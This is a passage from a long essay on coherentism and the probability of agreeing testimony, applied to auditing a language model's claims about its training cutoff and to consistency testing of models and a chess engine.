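Critics suspected that the requirement brought foundations back in. BonJour denied that spontaneous beliefs had any credibility of their own, and he disagreed with Lewis about whether witnesses who agree need any such credibility. Michael Williams instead located the foundations in the criteria of coherence, which coherentists use to decide which beliefs about the world to accept but don't hold open to revision in the same way. BonJour also assumed that people roughly know what they believe.

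Susan Haack's criticism in *Reply to BonJour* (1997) was more damaging. She points out that the requirement is ambiguous. It may mean that a system must include beliefs that some of its beliefs come from experience. A coherentist can accept this, but a fairy tale could also meet the requirement if its narrator claimed to have seen the events. Or it may mean that some of the beliefs must really come from experience. This guarantees contact with the world, but justification then no longer depends only on how beliefs relate to each other.

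BonJour came to agree, and conceded in *Haack on Justification and Experience* (1997) that no thoroughgoing coherentism was tenable. He had once replied that an invented system would fail in use, because the observations it predicted wouldn't occur. But to find out whether they had occurred, a person would need direct awareness of their own beliefs, which coherentists can't appeal to. BonJour still expected the correct theory to contain "a major coherentist component", and later defended foundationalism in the tradition of Descartes.

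Not everyone followed him. Ted Poston, for example, defended a version of coherentism based on explanation in a 2014 book. The Stanford Encyclopedia also describes a way to give experience a role without making any belief basic. A coherentist can say that experience is necessary for a belief to be justified, but that the belief's support comes only from its fit with the whole system of beliefs and experiences. On this view, Ric's beliefs lose their justification at the opera because they no longer fit his experience.

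Haack proposed a theory between foundationalism and coherentism, "foundherentism", which she explains with a crossword puzzle. A solver's confidence in an entry depends on its clue, which corresponds to experience, and on the entries that cross it, which correspond to other beliefs. How justified a belief is depends on how strongly the evidence supports it, how much of the relevant evidence the person has, and how secure the person's reasons are independently of the belief in question. The model's circular argument lacks this independence, because its claim to know nothing of later events can't support the January cutoff if the cutoff is its only reason for the claim.

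Haack openly counts experience as part of the evidence, but she denies that this creates a separate class of basic beliefs. Someone who sees a dog in the room is justified in believing it is there partly by how it looks, but nobody could believe that without other beliefs about dogs. BonJour doubted that this view differed clearly from foundationalism. If a basic belief is any belief with some justification that doesn't come from other beliefs, the belief about the dog probably counts as one. Haack's crossword analogy still helps an auditor, because a grid without clues can be filled in many ways, with entries that cross perfectly in all of them.

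### A system whose inputs are mostly text

BonJour was thinking of people who see and hear things for themselves, but a language model takes in mostly text. If it has beliefs at all, the best candidates for spontaneous beliefs are those about the text in front of it, such as the belief that a user's message mentions an election. It learns about the election itself only through what somebody wrote.

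That needn't cut the model off from the world. Schlick remarked that when we trace our own knowledge back, we find printed sentences and the words of teachers as well as our own observations. Much of what a model reads comes from people who saw what they were describing. But it also reads fairy tales, so it couldn't satisfy BonJour just by believing that what it reads is usually true. It would need beliefs about which kinds of text are reliable on which subjects.

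The cutoff date is a harder case. If a developer trains a model to answer "January" when asked for its cutoff date, the answer may be spontaneous in BonJour's sense, since the model doesn't infer it from anything. But BonJour's argument assumes that spontaneous beliefs are usually caused by the situations they describe. Here the cause is the developer's decision about what the model should say, which may not match what happened in the training run.

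Stability is also weaker evidence in a model. BonJour gave it weight only because new observations keep arriving that could upset the system. Training sets the numbers that store what a model has learned, and ordinary conversations usually don't change them. A model that gives the same answers in December as in June may have encountered nothing in between that could have changed them, and in that respect it resembles Ric at the opera. An auditor would get closer to BonJour's test by showing the model new documents that conflict with its earlier statements and observing what it revises.

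A model's claim that its sources are reliable just adds one more statement to the set the auditor is checking. An auditor who finds out what those sources were and whether they were accurate is relying on evidence from outside the set, which a strict coherentist can't do.

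## Whether agreement can create credibility that no single statement has

C. I. Lewis argued in 1946 that when several rather unreliable witnesses who haven't spoken to each other tell the same story, their agreement can make it highly probable, even if it was improbable to begin with. There are so many possible false stories that several false witnesses would hardly ever tell the same one. Lewis compared such a coincidence to drawing a marble from a very large lot several times and getting the one white marble every time.

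Lewis thought agreement could make reports more credible only if each report had some credibility by itself, as he held that apparent memories do. Otherwise, he wrote, no amount of agreement among those memories would make them credible, just as a novel's coherence is no reason to believe it. BonJour thought Lewis had misunderstood his own example of agreeing witnesses. Roche's *Coherentism, Truth, and Witness Agreement* quotes BonJour's claim that if the witnesses are really independent, enough agreement "will eventually dictate the hypothesis of truth telling", even if we know them all to be habitual liars.

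If BonJour is right, an auditor can make a model's statements credible by showing that they agree, even if none is known to be credible on its own. On Lewis's view, the auditor first needs some reason to think that the model is more likely to make each statement if it is true.

### Two worthless reports are worth nothing together

Let A be the claim that both witnesses report, E1 the fact that the first witness reports it, and E2 the fact that the second does. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy turns the dispute into a question about three conditions, with all probabilities strictly between 0 and 1:

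- Conditional Independence: P(E2 | E1 and A) = P(E2 | A), and P(E2 | E1 and not-A) = P(E2 | not-A).
- Nonfoundationalism: P(A | E1) = P(A), and P(A | E2) = P(A).
- Coherence Justification: P(A | E1 and E2) > P(A).

Conditional Independence means that once we know whether A is true, one report gives no further evidence about whether the other witness will make the same one. The reports can still be related, because each can depend on whether A is true. *Coherence & Confirmation* (Poston, 2021) gives the example of a father whose son reports a leak in the bathroom. The report gives the father more reason to expect the same report from his daughter. But if he already knows there is a leak, his son's report gives him no further reason to expect hers. Nonfoundationalism means that either report alone leaves the probability of A unchanged, and Coherence Justification means that the two together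 raise it.

BonJour's claim, put this way, is that all three conditions can hold at once. Michael Huemer proved in 1997 that they can't, and Erik Olsson gave a more general proof in 2002. The argument for two witnesses is short:

1. By Bayes's theorem, P(A | E1) = P(A) × P(E1 | A) / P(E1). Nonfoundationalism makes the left side equal to P(A), so P(E1 | A) = P(E1).
2. P(E1) is a weighted average of P(E1 | A) and P(E1 | not-A). If one of the two equals the average, so does the other. The first witness is therefore equally likely to report A whether it is true or false. Call this probability k.
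3. The same reasoning applies to the second witness. Call that probability m.
4. By Conditional Independence, the probability of getting both reports is k × m if A is true, and also k × m if A is false.
5. By Bayes's theorem again, P(A | E1 and E2) = P(A) × km / km = P(A), which contradicts Coherence Justification.

The same argument holds for any number of independent witnesses. Witnesses who meet the Nonfoundationalism condition are like people who flip a coin to decide what to say, so we would learn nothing if two of them agreed.

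If each report raises the probability of A even slightly, and Conditional Independence holds, then two reports together raise it more than either does alone. So agreement can increase credibility that the individual reports already have. Without Conditional Independence, two reports that each support A may together support it less than either does alone, or count against it.

### Ten weak witnesses, and the chance that they copied

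Suppose A starts with a probability of 10%, and each of ten independent witnesses reports A with probability 0.6 if it is true and 0.4 if it is false. One report of A multiplies the odds on A by 0.6/0.4, or 1.5, which raises the probability from 10% to about 14%. Ten such reports multiply the odds by 1.5^10, or about 58, which raises the probability to about 87%. Lewis was right that weak witnesses can make a strong case. But if each witness is equally likely to report A whether it is true or false, each report multiplies the odds by 1, so the probability stays at 10%.

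Now suppose there is a 1% chance that the witnesses weren't independent, and that nine of them just repeated what the first one said. The probability that all ten report A is then:

- if A is true, 0.99 × 0.6^10 + 0.01 × 0.6, or about 0.0120
- if A is false, 0.99 × 0.4^10 + 0.01 × 0.4, or about 0.0041

The ten reports now multiply the odds by only about 2.9.

| Chance that all ten copy one report | Probability of A after ten agreeing reports |
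|---|---|
| 0% | 86.5% |
| 1% | 24.5% |
| 50% | 14.4% |
| 100% | 14.3% |

A 1% chance of copying matters so much because independent witnesses this unreliable almost never all agree. All ten would report A only 0.6% of the time if A were true and 0.01% if it were false. Copiers always agree, so unanimous reports of A raise the probability of copying from 1% to about 86%.

Extra agreeing witnesses can make A less probable. With the same 1% chance of copying, the probability of A peaks at about 42% after six agreeing reports and then falls back towards 14%. *A latent dimension of Condorcet's jury theorem for multiple AI advisers* (Sasahara, Naito and Fujie, 2026) mentions related work on this "paradox of unanimity", in which overwhelming agreement is less reassuring if all the sources might have failed together.

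### Why the number of possible answers matters

Lewis's marble came from a very large lot, and the size of the lot matters. Olsson devised a model that shows this, which Poston works through. Two witnesses, Jones and Smith, both say that Forbes committed a crime. Either both saw it and always name the culprit, or both were too far away and name a suspect at random. Let r be the chance that they saw it and f the initial chance that Forbes is guilty. The probability of his guilt is r + f(1 − r) after one report, and after two it is

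(r + f²(1 − r)) / (r + f(1 − r)).

With r set at 10% and all suspects equally likely to be guilty, the results are:

| Number of suspects | Before any report | After one report | After two agreeing reports |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 50% | 55% | 59% |
| 10 | 10% | 19% | 57% |
| 100 | 1% | 11% | 92% |

Two people guessing at random between two suspects will both name a particular one, say Forbes, a quarter of the time, so their agreement is weak evidence that they saw anything. With a hundred suspects, they would both name him only once in ten thousand times. If the chance that they were reliable was 10% beforehand, their agreement now raises it to about 92%. An auditor therefore learns more from matching answers to "In which month does your training data end?" than from matching answers to "Does it end in January?", provided that wrong answers are spread across the months.

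The model doesn't support BonJour's claim, because each report in it has some credibility from the start. If r is zero, the formulas give the same probability of guilt, f, after one report or two. Olsson proved that in this model agreement raises the probability of guilt only if a single report also raises it.

Because wrong answers scatter, programmers can also improve a model's accuracy by asking it the same question many times and taking the most common answer. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) notes that this can work even for a model that is right only 30% of the time, if its wrong answers are all different. But if the model gave the same wrong answer 40% of the time, that answer would be the most common. Many questions have a popular wrong answer, and *Inferred Generative-Process Diversity Predicts Correlated Failure Across Language Models* (2026) cautions that raw agreement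 depends on how strongly the wrong options attract models as well as on the number of options.

### What BonJour's defenders can save

In the case with ten suspects, one report that Forbes is guilty nearly doubles the probability that Forbes is guilty, to 19%, but the report is still far more likely to be false than true. Roche thinks BonJour had this kind of case in mind. On his reading, a witness has no credibility when P(A | E1) is 0.5, meaning the report is as likely to be false as true, rather than when P(A | E1) equals P(A), meaning the report doesn't change the probability of A.

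The two readings differ when there are many ways to lie. Suppose there are ten suspects, and a witness is equally likely to be a truth-teller, who always names the culprit, or a liar, who names one of the other nine at random. If the witness names Forbes, the probability that Forbes is guilty rises from 10% to 50%. If a second, independent witness of the same kind also names him, it rises to 90%. On Roche's reading, neither witness had any credibility, yet their agreement was powerful evidence. A report would leave the probability unchanged only if the witness were nine times as likely to be a liar as a truth-teller. Roche thinks it unfair to test coherentism under such bad conditions, and would test it where we don't know how reliable the sources are.

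He also argues that coherentists can accept individual credibility. In a case adapted from BonJour, a man called Norman is reliably clairvoyant without knowing it, and his clairvoyance makes him believe that the President is in New York. A coherentist would say that this belief is unjustified, because nothing else Norman believes supports it. But because his clairvoyance is reliable, his having the belief still makes it more likely that the President is there.

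Roche's reading makes BonJour's claim compatible with the theorem, but agreement then raises credibility only because each report was already evidence. Olsson objects that if we treat truth-telling and lying as equally likely and allow more than two answers, we have already given every report some credibility before considering coherence. BonJour had said he could do without that initial credibility. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy also calls Roche's sense of "no credibility" non-standard. An auditor who accepts Roche's sense still needs to know that the model's statements are better than noise.

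Huemer changed his mind about his own proof, and in *Does Probability Theory Refute Coherentism?*, an account of his 2011 paper of the same name, he argues that Conditional Independence is stronger than coherentists need. They only have to rule out cases such as a second witness who asks the first what to say. A weaker condition does this: P(E2 | E1 and A) > P(E2 | E1 and not-A). It requires that, once the first witness has asserted A, the second is more likely to agree if A is true than if it is false.

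This condition is compatible with the other two, but it has a strange consequence. Suppose A has a 50% chance of being true. If A is true, the two witnesses are equally likely to both assert it or both stay silent. If A is false, exactly one of them asserts it, with equal probability for each. A single report then leaves the probability of A at 50%, while two reports make A certain, and so do two silences. Huemer shows that if we keep Nonfoundationalism and Coherence Justification, two witnesses who both fail to assert A will always make it more probable.

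He therefore revised Nonfoundationalism too. His new version is P(A | E1 and not-E2) = P(A), and the same with the witnesses swapped, so that a report makes no difference if the other witness doesn't back it up. The revised conditions are consistent with Coherence Justification and avoid the problem about silence, but they give up the original idea that one report alone doesn't support A. After the first report, the second witness may still agree, which would make A more probable, or not agree, which would leave its probability where it started. The probability of A after the first report is the weighted average of these two cases, so it is already higher than it was at the start.

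An auditor would also need a reason to think that the second answer is more likely to match the first when the first is true. In his review of Olsson's *Against Coherence*, Huemer (2006) conceded that it was no clearer how a coherentist could justify this assumption than how one could justify independence and individual credibility. He still doesn't find coherentism plausible.

One of Ted Poston's two defences of BonJour, in *Coherence & Confirmation*, accepts the theorem but holds that noticing an agreement can change how strongly each report counts as evidence. He gives the example of a curious shadow he saw one night in his two-year-old son's room and dismissed. Over the next few days his son said something like "snake", and then his six-year-old daughter said "Oh, it's a snake". His children often pretended to see animals, so neither remark alone would have made him act, but the two remarks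 and the shadow together led him to search the room, and he found a snake.

Poston models this as a person who starts out certain that the reports are random and drops that certainty on seeing that they agree. The usual Bayesian rule for learning from evidence can never lower a probability of 1, so Poston needs a different rule. It is simpler to suppose that the person was never quite certain, in which case each report had slight credibility all along. Poston replies that a rational person need not be moved by each report, even if an ideal reasoner might be. He also offers a version that replaces the new rule by adding the proposition "the evidence is coherent" to the evidence. But his conditions for that version allow agreement to lower a claim's probability.

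Poston (2021) argues in *Explanatory coherence and the impossibility of confirmation by coherence* that BonJour's claim fails only because of the probabilistic framework. He uses Thagard's method, which scores each division of the claims into accepted and rejected by the number of links it respects. With one witness, the hypotheses that the witness is truthful and that the witness is misleading explain the report equally well, and accepting either one scores 2. With two witnesses who agree and have had no observed contact, the best division accepts that both are truthful and independent, and scores 12.

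That result is less impressive because the alternative scores only one point lower. By Poston's own list of links, accepting that both witnesses are misleading and colluding scores 11. The difference comes from the fact that nobody observed any contact between the witnesses, which independence explains and collusion doesn't. An auditor also can't tell from the score how probable a statement is, and the score would be the same for two suspects as for a hundred. Poston accepts that agreement between coin-flipping witnesses shows nothing, and he gets this answer by leaving the hypothesis of truth-telling out of the model. Whoever builds the model therefore has to decide beforehand whether the witnesses might be responding to the truth.

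The theorem may not be about coherentism at all. McGrew (2015), in *Why Bayesian Coherentism Isn't Coherentism*, argues that the debate confuses a belief's own justification with its power to confirm other claims. Coherentists reject basic beliefs, but they can accept that one belief confirms another. For example, the belief that a bag contains only even-numbered balls confirms that the next ball drawn won't be a three. McGrew also points out that the theorem takes as given that the witnesses made their reports, which is the kind of starting point that foundationalists want and strict coherentists reject.

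Her argument may well protect coherentism, but it doesn't help a coherence audit. The auditor already knows from the transcript what the model said, and still has to determine whether the model's saying it is evidence that it is true. The theorem applies directly to that question.

### One model is not ten witnesses

Ten answers from one model come from a single source, so they aren't equivalent to the testimony of ten separate witnesses. If the auditor asks the question repeatedly within a single conversation, the model can read its earlier answers before giving the next one, like a witness who has heard all the previous testimony. Huemer's review makes the related point that a person who repeats an improbable story doesn't make it much more coherent.

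Asking in ten separate conversations prevents that kind of copying, but it doesn't make the answers conditionally independent, because they all come from the same training data and weights. Suppose the invented model's data really end in May, and the auditor somehow knows this. If the model says "January" in the first conversation, the auditor has still learned something about what it tends to say, and should expect "January" in the second. Conditional Independence requires that, once the truth is known, the first answer make no difference to what the auditor expects from the second.

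Flips of a bent coin work the same way. The flips are independent for someone who knows exactly how the coin is bent, but each head gives anyone else a reason to expect another. An auditor without ground truth likewise doesn't know how the model is biased on a given question.

Fortuna and Bertalanič (2026), in *Shared Item-Level Error Limits the Aggregation of Small Language Models*, measured how much averaging a model's answers reduces its error. They collected 2.51 million answers from 15 fairly small models to 529 Fermi questions, which ask for quantities that people can only estimate. They separated the error common to all of a model's answers to a question from the variation between those answers. The variation behaved as if it were independent from one answer to the next, but in the typical model the common error accounted for about 91% of the total variance, so thirty answers were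 equivalent to about 1.1 independent ones. Averaging thirty answers reduced the typical model's error by 1.7%. If the answers had been unbiased on each question, averaging would have reduced it by 74% to 79%.

Increasing the randomness of the answers changed the error of the averaged answers by at most about 1%. The experimenters also had copies of a model read each other's answers and revise their own. Three rounds of this removed 93% of the disagreement but left the shared error almost unchanged.

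Agreement among repeated answers is more useful on some other tasks. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* gives figures for PaLM-540B, an older Google model, on school mathematics problems. The model got 56.5% right with one attempt at each problem and 74.4% when its most common answer from forty attempts was used. Slips in working seem to lead to many different wrong answers, while correct working keeps leading to the same right one. So repetition can correct a model's occasional slips but not the mistakes it makes consistently. Both teams needed the correct answers to measure how much repetition had helped.

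Unanimity is a warning sign in a model that often makes mistakes. Sasahara and colleagues calculate that if twenty independent advisers are each right 90% of the time, they will split with at least two on each side in about 61% of cases. If a model with that record nearly always gives twenty matching answers, either its errors tend to occur together or most of the questions are much easier for it than the rest. The matching answers don't show which, because they look the same whether they are right or wrong.

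Using different models helps only partly, because they often share errors too. For example, *Agreement Overstates Evidence* (2026) estimates that ten models acting as judges provide about as much evidence as 3.5 independent judges would.

By Lewis's reasoning, ten answers of "January" from the invented model are strong evidence of its cutoff only if wrong answers would probably have scattered across the dozens of months it could name. If its developer trained it to say "January", it will give that answer every time, right or wrong. If the developer would have chosen "January" whatever the real cutoff was, even the first answer is no evidence, and by the theorem's arithmetic neither are the other nine. Varying the questions may not help. If the model infers its ignorance of the March election from its supposed cutoff, its statement about the election adds no independent evidence.

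## Whether a more coherent set is more likely to be true

If an auditor has several independent sources, each with some credibility of its own, rather than ten answers from one model, agreement among the sources can make their statements more probable. It doesn't follow that the more coherent of two sets is more probable, but an auditor who ranks models or rival sets of answers by how well the answers fit together has to assume something like this. To test the assumption, philosophers needed a way to measure coherence numerically.

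### Scoring coherence

The simplest serious proposal, which Erik Olsson and David Glass published separately in 2002, measures overlap:

P(A and B) / P(A or B).

This is the chance that both statements are true, given that at least one is. It runs from 0 to 1. Tomoji Shogenji's measure, from 1999, compares the chance that both are true with what it would be if they had nothing to do with each other:

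P(A and B) / (P(A) × P(B)).

A score of 1 means the statements are unrelated, a higher score means they support each other, and there is no upper limit.

If A and B each have a probability of 0.2 and the chance that both are true is 0.1, the chance that at least one is true is 0.3. The overlap is 0.1/0.3, or about 0.33. Shogenji's score is 0.1/0.04, or 2.5, so A and B are 2.5 times as likely to be true together as they would be if they were independent.

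Branden Fitelson's 2003 coherence measure uses a standard way of scoring how strongly evidence supports a claim. It scores the support that each statement, or group of statements, gets from others in the set, then averages the scores. Logically equivalent statements get the highest score.

These measures can disagree about which of two sets is more coherent. In *Why Coherence Matters*, Hartmann and Trpin (2023) describe two parties, each with witnesses who report that Mr A came and that Ms B came. At the first party, Mr A had a 90% chance of coming. Ms B avoids him, so her chance was 90% if he stayed away and 60% if he came. At the second, Mr A had a 10% chance of coming. Ms B enjoys his company there, so her chance was 10% if he stayed away and 50% if he came.

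| | Overlap | Shogenji's score |
|---|---|---|
| Ms B avoids Mr A | 0.55 | 0.95 |
| Ms B enjoys his company | 0.26 | 3.57 |

The overlap measure gives a higher score to the party where each guest's presence makes the other's less likely. Hartmann and Trpin think this is clearly wrong, and propose dividing the overlap by what it would be if the statements were unrelated. The first party then scores 0.93 and the second 4.25.

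Shogenji's measure scores only the set as a whole, so three statements that support each other in pairs can still score 1, as if they were unrelated. Measuring support within the set takes a lot of computation, though. One measure that compares groups of statements needs 28,501 calculations for ten statements and about 1.7 billion for twenty, so it can't be used for an audit with a few hundred answers.

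### Tweety the penguin

Peter Klein and Ted Warfield argued in 1994 that a more coherent set can be less likely to be true. They used a detective story, but the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy gives a simpler example. Jane says that Tweety is a bird, and Carl says that Tweety can't fly. These statements fit together badly, since most birds fly. Then Rick says that Tweety is a penguin, and the three statements fit together well. But three statements can't be more likely to be true together than two of them are, and Rick's statement adds something that could be false, so it makes the set less likely to be true even though it makes it more coherent.

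Some invented numbers show how this works. Before anyone says anything, let Tweety have a 1% chance of being a penguin, 1% of being some other flightless bird, 48% of being a bird that flies, 48% of being a flightless animal of another kind, and 2% of being a flying animal of another kind. Jane's and Carl's statements have a 2% chance of both being true, and Shogenji's score for them is 0.08. With Rick's statement the score rises to 4, and the chance that all three are true is 1%. (The overlap measure misses the improvement. Adding a statement can never raise its score, which is one of the main complaints against it.)

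The argument leaves out the fact that Jane, Carl and Rick said these things. Their reports are evidence, and we have to count them when we work out how likely the statements are. Olsson (2005), in *The Impossibility of Coherence*, calls leaving them out "the propositional fallacy". He and Luc Bovens had already found a case in which the larger, more coherent set becomes the more probable one once we count the reports.

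The same happens with Tweety if the three sources are independent and each is four times as likely to make their statement if it is true as if it is false. After Jane and Carl speak, the chance that both are right is about 8%. After Rick speaks too, the chance that all three are right is about 14%. An auditor with a transcript should make the same correction.

It is therefore better to ask whether a coherence measure is truth-conducive, meaning that among sets of statements that sources have actually made, a higher score implies a higher probability that the whole set is true, other things being equal. Those other things must include the reliability of the sources. Otherwise, a fairly incoherent story from very reliable witnesses could be more likely to be true than a coherent one from unreliable witnesses, even if the measure had no flaw.

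### Two witnesses who agree completely

Even with reliability held equal, a more coherent set is not necessarily more likely to be true. Olsson proved this with a very simple case, in which two independent witnesses assert the same claim. Each has some chance of being reliable. A reliable witness asserts the claim if and only if it is true. An unreliable witness asserts it at a rate equal to its prior probability, whether or not it is true, so they assert a claim with a prior probability of 10% in 10% of cases. One of these witnesses can be reliable while the other isn't, unlike Jones and Smith in the earlier case, who either both saw the crime or both missed it.

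If h is the prior probability of the claim and r is each witness's chance of being reliable, the probability of the claim after both have asserted it is

(h + r(1 − h))² / (h + r²(1 − h)).

Shogenji's score for two identical statements is 1/h, so it is higher for more surprising claims.

| Prior probability | Shogenji's score | Probability after both reports, r = 0.5 | Probability after both reports, r = 0.1 |
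|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 10 | 93% | 33% |
| 30% | 3.33 | 89% | 45% |
| 50% | 2 | 90% | 60% |
| 90% | 1.11 | 98% | 92% |

A more coherent pair can be less likely to be true. When r is 0.5, agreement on a claim with a prior of 50% has a coherence score of 2 and raises the claim's probability to 0.90. Agreement on a claim with a prior of 90% has a coherence score of only 1.11 but raises the probability to 0.98.

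Reversing the ranking wouldn't help, because agreement on the 10% claim scores highest and also gives a higher probability than agreement on the 50% claim. This happens because, as in the case with a hundred suspects, agreement on an improbable claim is a sign that the witnesses are reliable. So as the prior rises, the probability after both reports first falls and then rises. It is lowest when the prior is r/(1 + r), which is about 33% when r is 0.5 and about 9% when r is 0.1.

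Olsson's proof moves this low point by changing r. It starts with any measure that gives different scores to two claims whose priors are both below 50%. If the claim with the lower prior gets the higher score, a small enough r puts the low point below both priors, and the claim with the higher score ends up less probable than the other. If the claim with the higher prior gets the higher score, an r close enough to 1 puts the low point above both priors, and the claim with the higher score again ends up less probable. A further step extends the result to priors of 50% and above.

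The theorem assumes that the score depends only on the probabilities of the statements, not on who made them. A measure can avoid the theorem's conclusion only by giving every pair of identical statements the same score. The overlap measure always gives such pairs a score of 1, so it can't distinguish a claim whose probability ends up at 33% from one that ends up at 92%.

### Holding the prior fixed

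One reply is that Olsson should have compared only sets that were equally probable before anyone testified, in which case his counterexample disappears. Olsson rejects this condition because a set's prior probability isn't separate from its coherence. Shogenji's coherence score, for example, depends heavily on the prior.

Luc Bovens and Stephan Hartmann accept the condition and get a negative result anyway. They first published it in a 2003 book, and Bovens and Hartmann (2006), in *An Impossibility Result for Coherence Rankings*, restate it as a conflict among four assumptions:

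- The more coherent a set is, the more confident we should be that it is true, other things being equal.
- Coherence applies to sets of any size.
- We can rank any two sets by coherence.
- The ranking depends only on the probabilities of the statements and their combinations.

Their proof compares two sets of three statements. Each set has a 5% chance of being entirely true before anyone asserts it, but the sets differ in which combinations of statements are likely to be false.

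| | None false | One false | Two false | All three false |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Set X | 5% | 30% | 10% | 55% |
| Set Y | 5% | 20% | 70% | 5% |

Suppose independent sources assert the statements. If each source is ten times as likely to assert a true statement as a false one, X has a 61% chance of being entirely true and Y has a 65% chance. If each is only twice as likely, the chances are 17% for X and 15% for Y. Reliable sources seldom make two mistakes, so the main risk is a single false statement, which is more likely in X. Less reliable sources make two mistakes often enough for Y's 70% to matter. Whichever set a measure ranks as more coherent, that set is less likely to be entirely true at some level of source reliability.

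The conflict does not arise for pairs of statements. If two pairs come from independent, equally reliable sources and have the same prior probability of both statements being true, the usual measures all rank them correctly.

Bovens and Hartmann would give up the assumption that we can rank any two sets by coherence. Some sets mix support and conflict in such complicated ways that calling one more coherent than another may make no sense. Hartmann and Bovens (2005) also explored splitting coherence into several components, which don't combine into a single measure. Olsson objects that the proof doesn't force anyone to give up ranking, because a measure could give X and Y the same coherence score. That would preserve the ranking but make it rather empty, since X and Y aren't equally probable at either level of reliability.

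Other critics want to hold more factors equal. The Stanford Encyclopedia warns that if enough is held fixed, coherence becomes truth-conducive by definition. Huemer instead objects to the independence condition, for the reasons he gave in the dispute over agreeing witnesses.

### A rule of thumb

The theorems are about whether higher coherence always goes with higher probability. The philosopher Staffan Angere used computer simulations to test whether it usually does. In *The defeasible nature of coherentist justification* (2007), he argues that coherence can be a fallible sign of probability, and finds that several of the proposed measures do provide such a sign. For almost all the established measures, higher coherence goes with higher probability in most cases.

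That is more favorable to coherence than the theorems are, but Angere's *Coherence as a heuristic* (2008) qualifies it. When we know very little, all the measures he compared are about equally good, and so is the prior probability alone. An auditor in that position could skip the coherence score and ask how plausible the statements were to begin with.

Hartmann and Trpin held the prior fixed in their own simulations, so it couldn't account for the results. They generated random sets of two to seven statements and checked how well four overlap-based scores separated the sets that were entirely true from the rest. All four beat chance, and their new measure was among the best. But the simulations required each statement to have a true piece of evidence in its favour, a condition Hartmann and Trpin added because fairy tales are coherent too. An auditor who has only the model's statements can't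 tell whether the statements meet that condition.

Results can be worse when people use coherence to decide what to believe next. In the simulations in *Coherentist Echo Chambers* (Justin and Trpin, 2025), this reasoning could trap agents in echo chambers even though they were behaving rationally.

According to Shogenji (2007), in *Why does coherence appear truth-conducive?*, coherence looks like a sign of truth because a higher degree of coherence indicates that the evidence supports each statement more strongly. In this account, the support from the evidence raises the probability that the statements are true, and the fit between them plays no independent role.

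Coherence might instead be evidence that the sources are reliable. In Olsson's case with r at 0.5, two witnesses who agree on the 10% claim each have an 85% chance of being reliable, compared with 60% for the 50% claim and 51% for the 90% claim. Shogenji's score ranks the three claims in the same order. Olsson and Stefan Schubert showed that some measures are "reliability conducive" in a standard case of agreeing witnesses, meaning that the witnesses are more likely to be reliable when the score is higher. Schubert then proved in 2012 that no measure is reliability conducive in general.

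Roche's *On the truth-conduciveness of coherence* contains the one positive result, which is loosely a theorem. Roche argues that when all we know about someone is that they believe a certain claim, learning that their whole system of beliefs is coherent should make us more confident in that claim. If the claim is true, it is more likely that all their beliefs are true, which makes it more likely that the beliefs are consistent, and therefore that they are coherent. When one thing makes another more likely, the second also makes the first more likely, so coherence raises the probability of the claim.

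Support doesn't always pass along a chain like this. The claim that a card is a heart supports the claim that it is red, which supports the claim that it is a diamond, but no heart is a diamond. Roche therefore needs extra assumptions, which seem plausible enough.

He doesn't think the result should reassure coherentists much. Mere consistency also raises the probability, and in one set of numbers he uses, it accounts for nearly all of the increase. The claim's probability starts at 26%, rises to 48% if the person's beliefs are consistent, and reaches 50% if they are coherent. It isn't guaranteed to reach even 50%. We also usually know more about a believer than one of their beliefs. An auditor may know, for instance, that the developer trained the model to give a certain answer.

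By the same reasoning, a lack of coherence makes the claim less likely, though with those numbers its probability only falls from 26% to 24%. Many philosophers who doubt that coherence shows beliefs to be true still think incoherence is often a good reason to consider revising them. Revision isn't always needed, since Jane and Carl's statements about Tweety cohered badly but would both be true if Tweety were a penguin.

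### Ranking models by a coherence score

Both theorems assume that the sources are equally reliable, but an auditor comparing two models is often trying to find out how reliable each one is. Comparing two sets of answers from the same model makes equal reliability more plausible, but then the answers aren't independent of each other.

To use any of these measures, the auditor also needs to know how likely the statements were, separately and together, before the model made them. If the auditor takes these probabilities from the model itself, as some methods for language models do, the score shows how well the answers fit the model's own assumptions about which statements tend to be true together. A model could score very well even if those assumptions were consistent but wrong.

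Asking every model the same questions in the same format would remove some unfair comparisons. For example, if one model repeats that its data end "in January 2026" and another repeats "in the 2020s", the first gets a higher Shogenji score only because its claim is more surprising. The auditor could then test whether the score predicts accuracy on similar questions with known answers. If it does, there is some reason to trust the score on the other questions, but that reason depends on having the known answers.

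Without such a test, a low score is most useful for choosing which answers to investigate, but the less coherent answers may still be the accurate ones. Suppose one model gives the three statements from the invented audit, while another says that its developer lists January as its cutoff but that it can name the winner of the March election. The first account is neater and would probably score higher, but the second may be correct, since a published cutoff can be a few months too early.

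## What a consistency check proves about a model's answers

An auditor can run a consistency check with only a rule that the true answers must obey, without knowing the prior probability of the model's statements. Fluri and colleagues introduced the method in a general form, in which if a set of questions satisfies some relation P, the true answers must satisfy some relation Q.

P(x₁, x₂, …) ⟹ Q(y₁, y₂, …)

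In the World Cup example, P is the fact that a team must survive the group stage to win the tournament, and Q requires the forecast for surviving to be at least as high as the forecast for winning. If the model's answers don't satisfy Q, at least one of them is wrong.

Software testers have used the same idea for decades. Suppose a program calculates sines to a hundred digits and nobody has a table to check it against. A tester can still run it on x and π − x, whose sines are equal. If the outputs differ by more than rounding error, the program has a bug. Chen, Cheung and Yiu named this approach in a 1998 technical report, *Metamorphic Testing*, and recommended it for finding errors in programs that had apparently passed earlier tests. Testers now apply it to language models too. One automated tool, *LLMORPH* (2026), uses 36 of the 191 rules of this kind that its developers have collected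 for language tasks.

A violation proves an error only if the rule has no exceptions. The rule that two wordings of a question must get the same answer is less reliable than the rule about sines, because the wordings may differ slightly in meaning. Fluri and colleagues mostly kept to strict rules, accepting that they would find fewer errors.

### Errors in a chess program

They mainly tested the chess program Leela Chess Zero, which rates each position from −1, a loss for the player to move, to 1, a win. The rules of chess imply that some positions must have equal ratings. For instance, rotating the board makes no difference if there are no pawns and nobody can castle. If a player has only one legal move, playing it can't change who is winning.

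| What should leave the rating unchanged | Positions tested | Rating moved by over 0.05 | By over 0.25 | By over 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rotating or reflecting a board without pawns | 200,000 | 20.2% | 0.6% | 0.09% |
| Playing Leela's own recommended move | 400,000 | 19.5% | 0.2% | 0.03% |
| Playing the only legal move | 400,000 | 6.3% | 0.05% | 0.01% |
| Swapping the two sides' positions | 400,000 | 0.4% | 0.01% | under 0.01% |

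Large failures were rare. In one position from a master-level game, Leela gave Black a 68% chance of winning and recommended a rook move. After that move, it put Black's chances at 0% because White could now checkmate.

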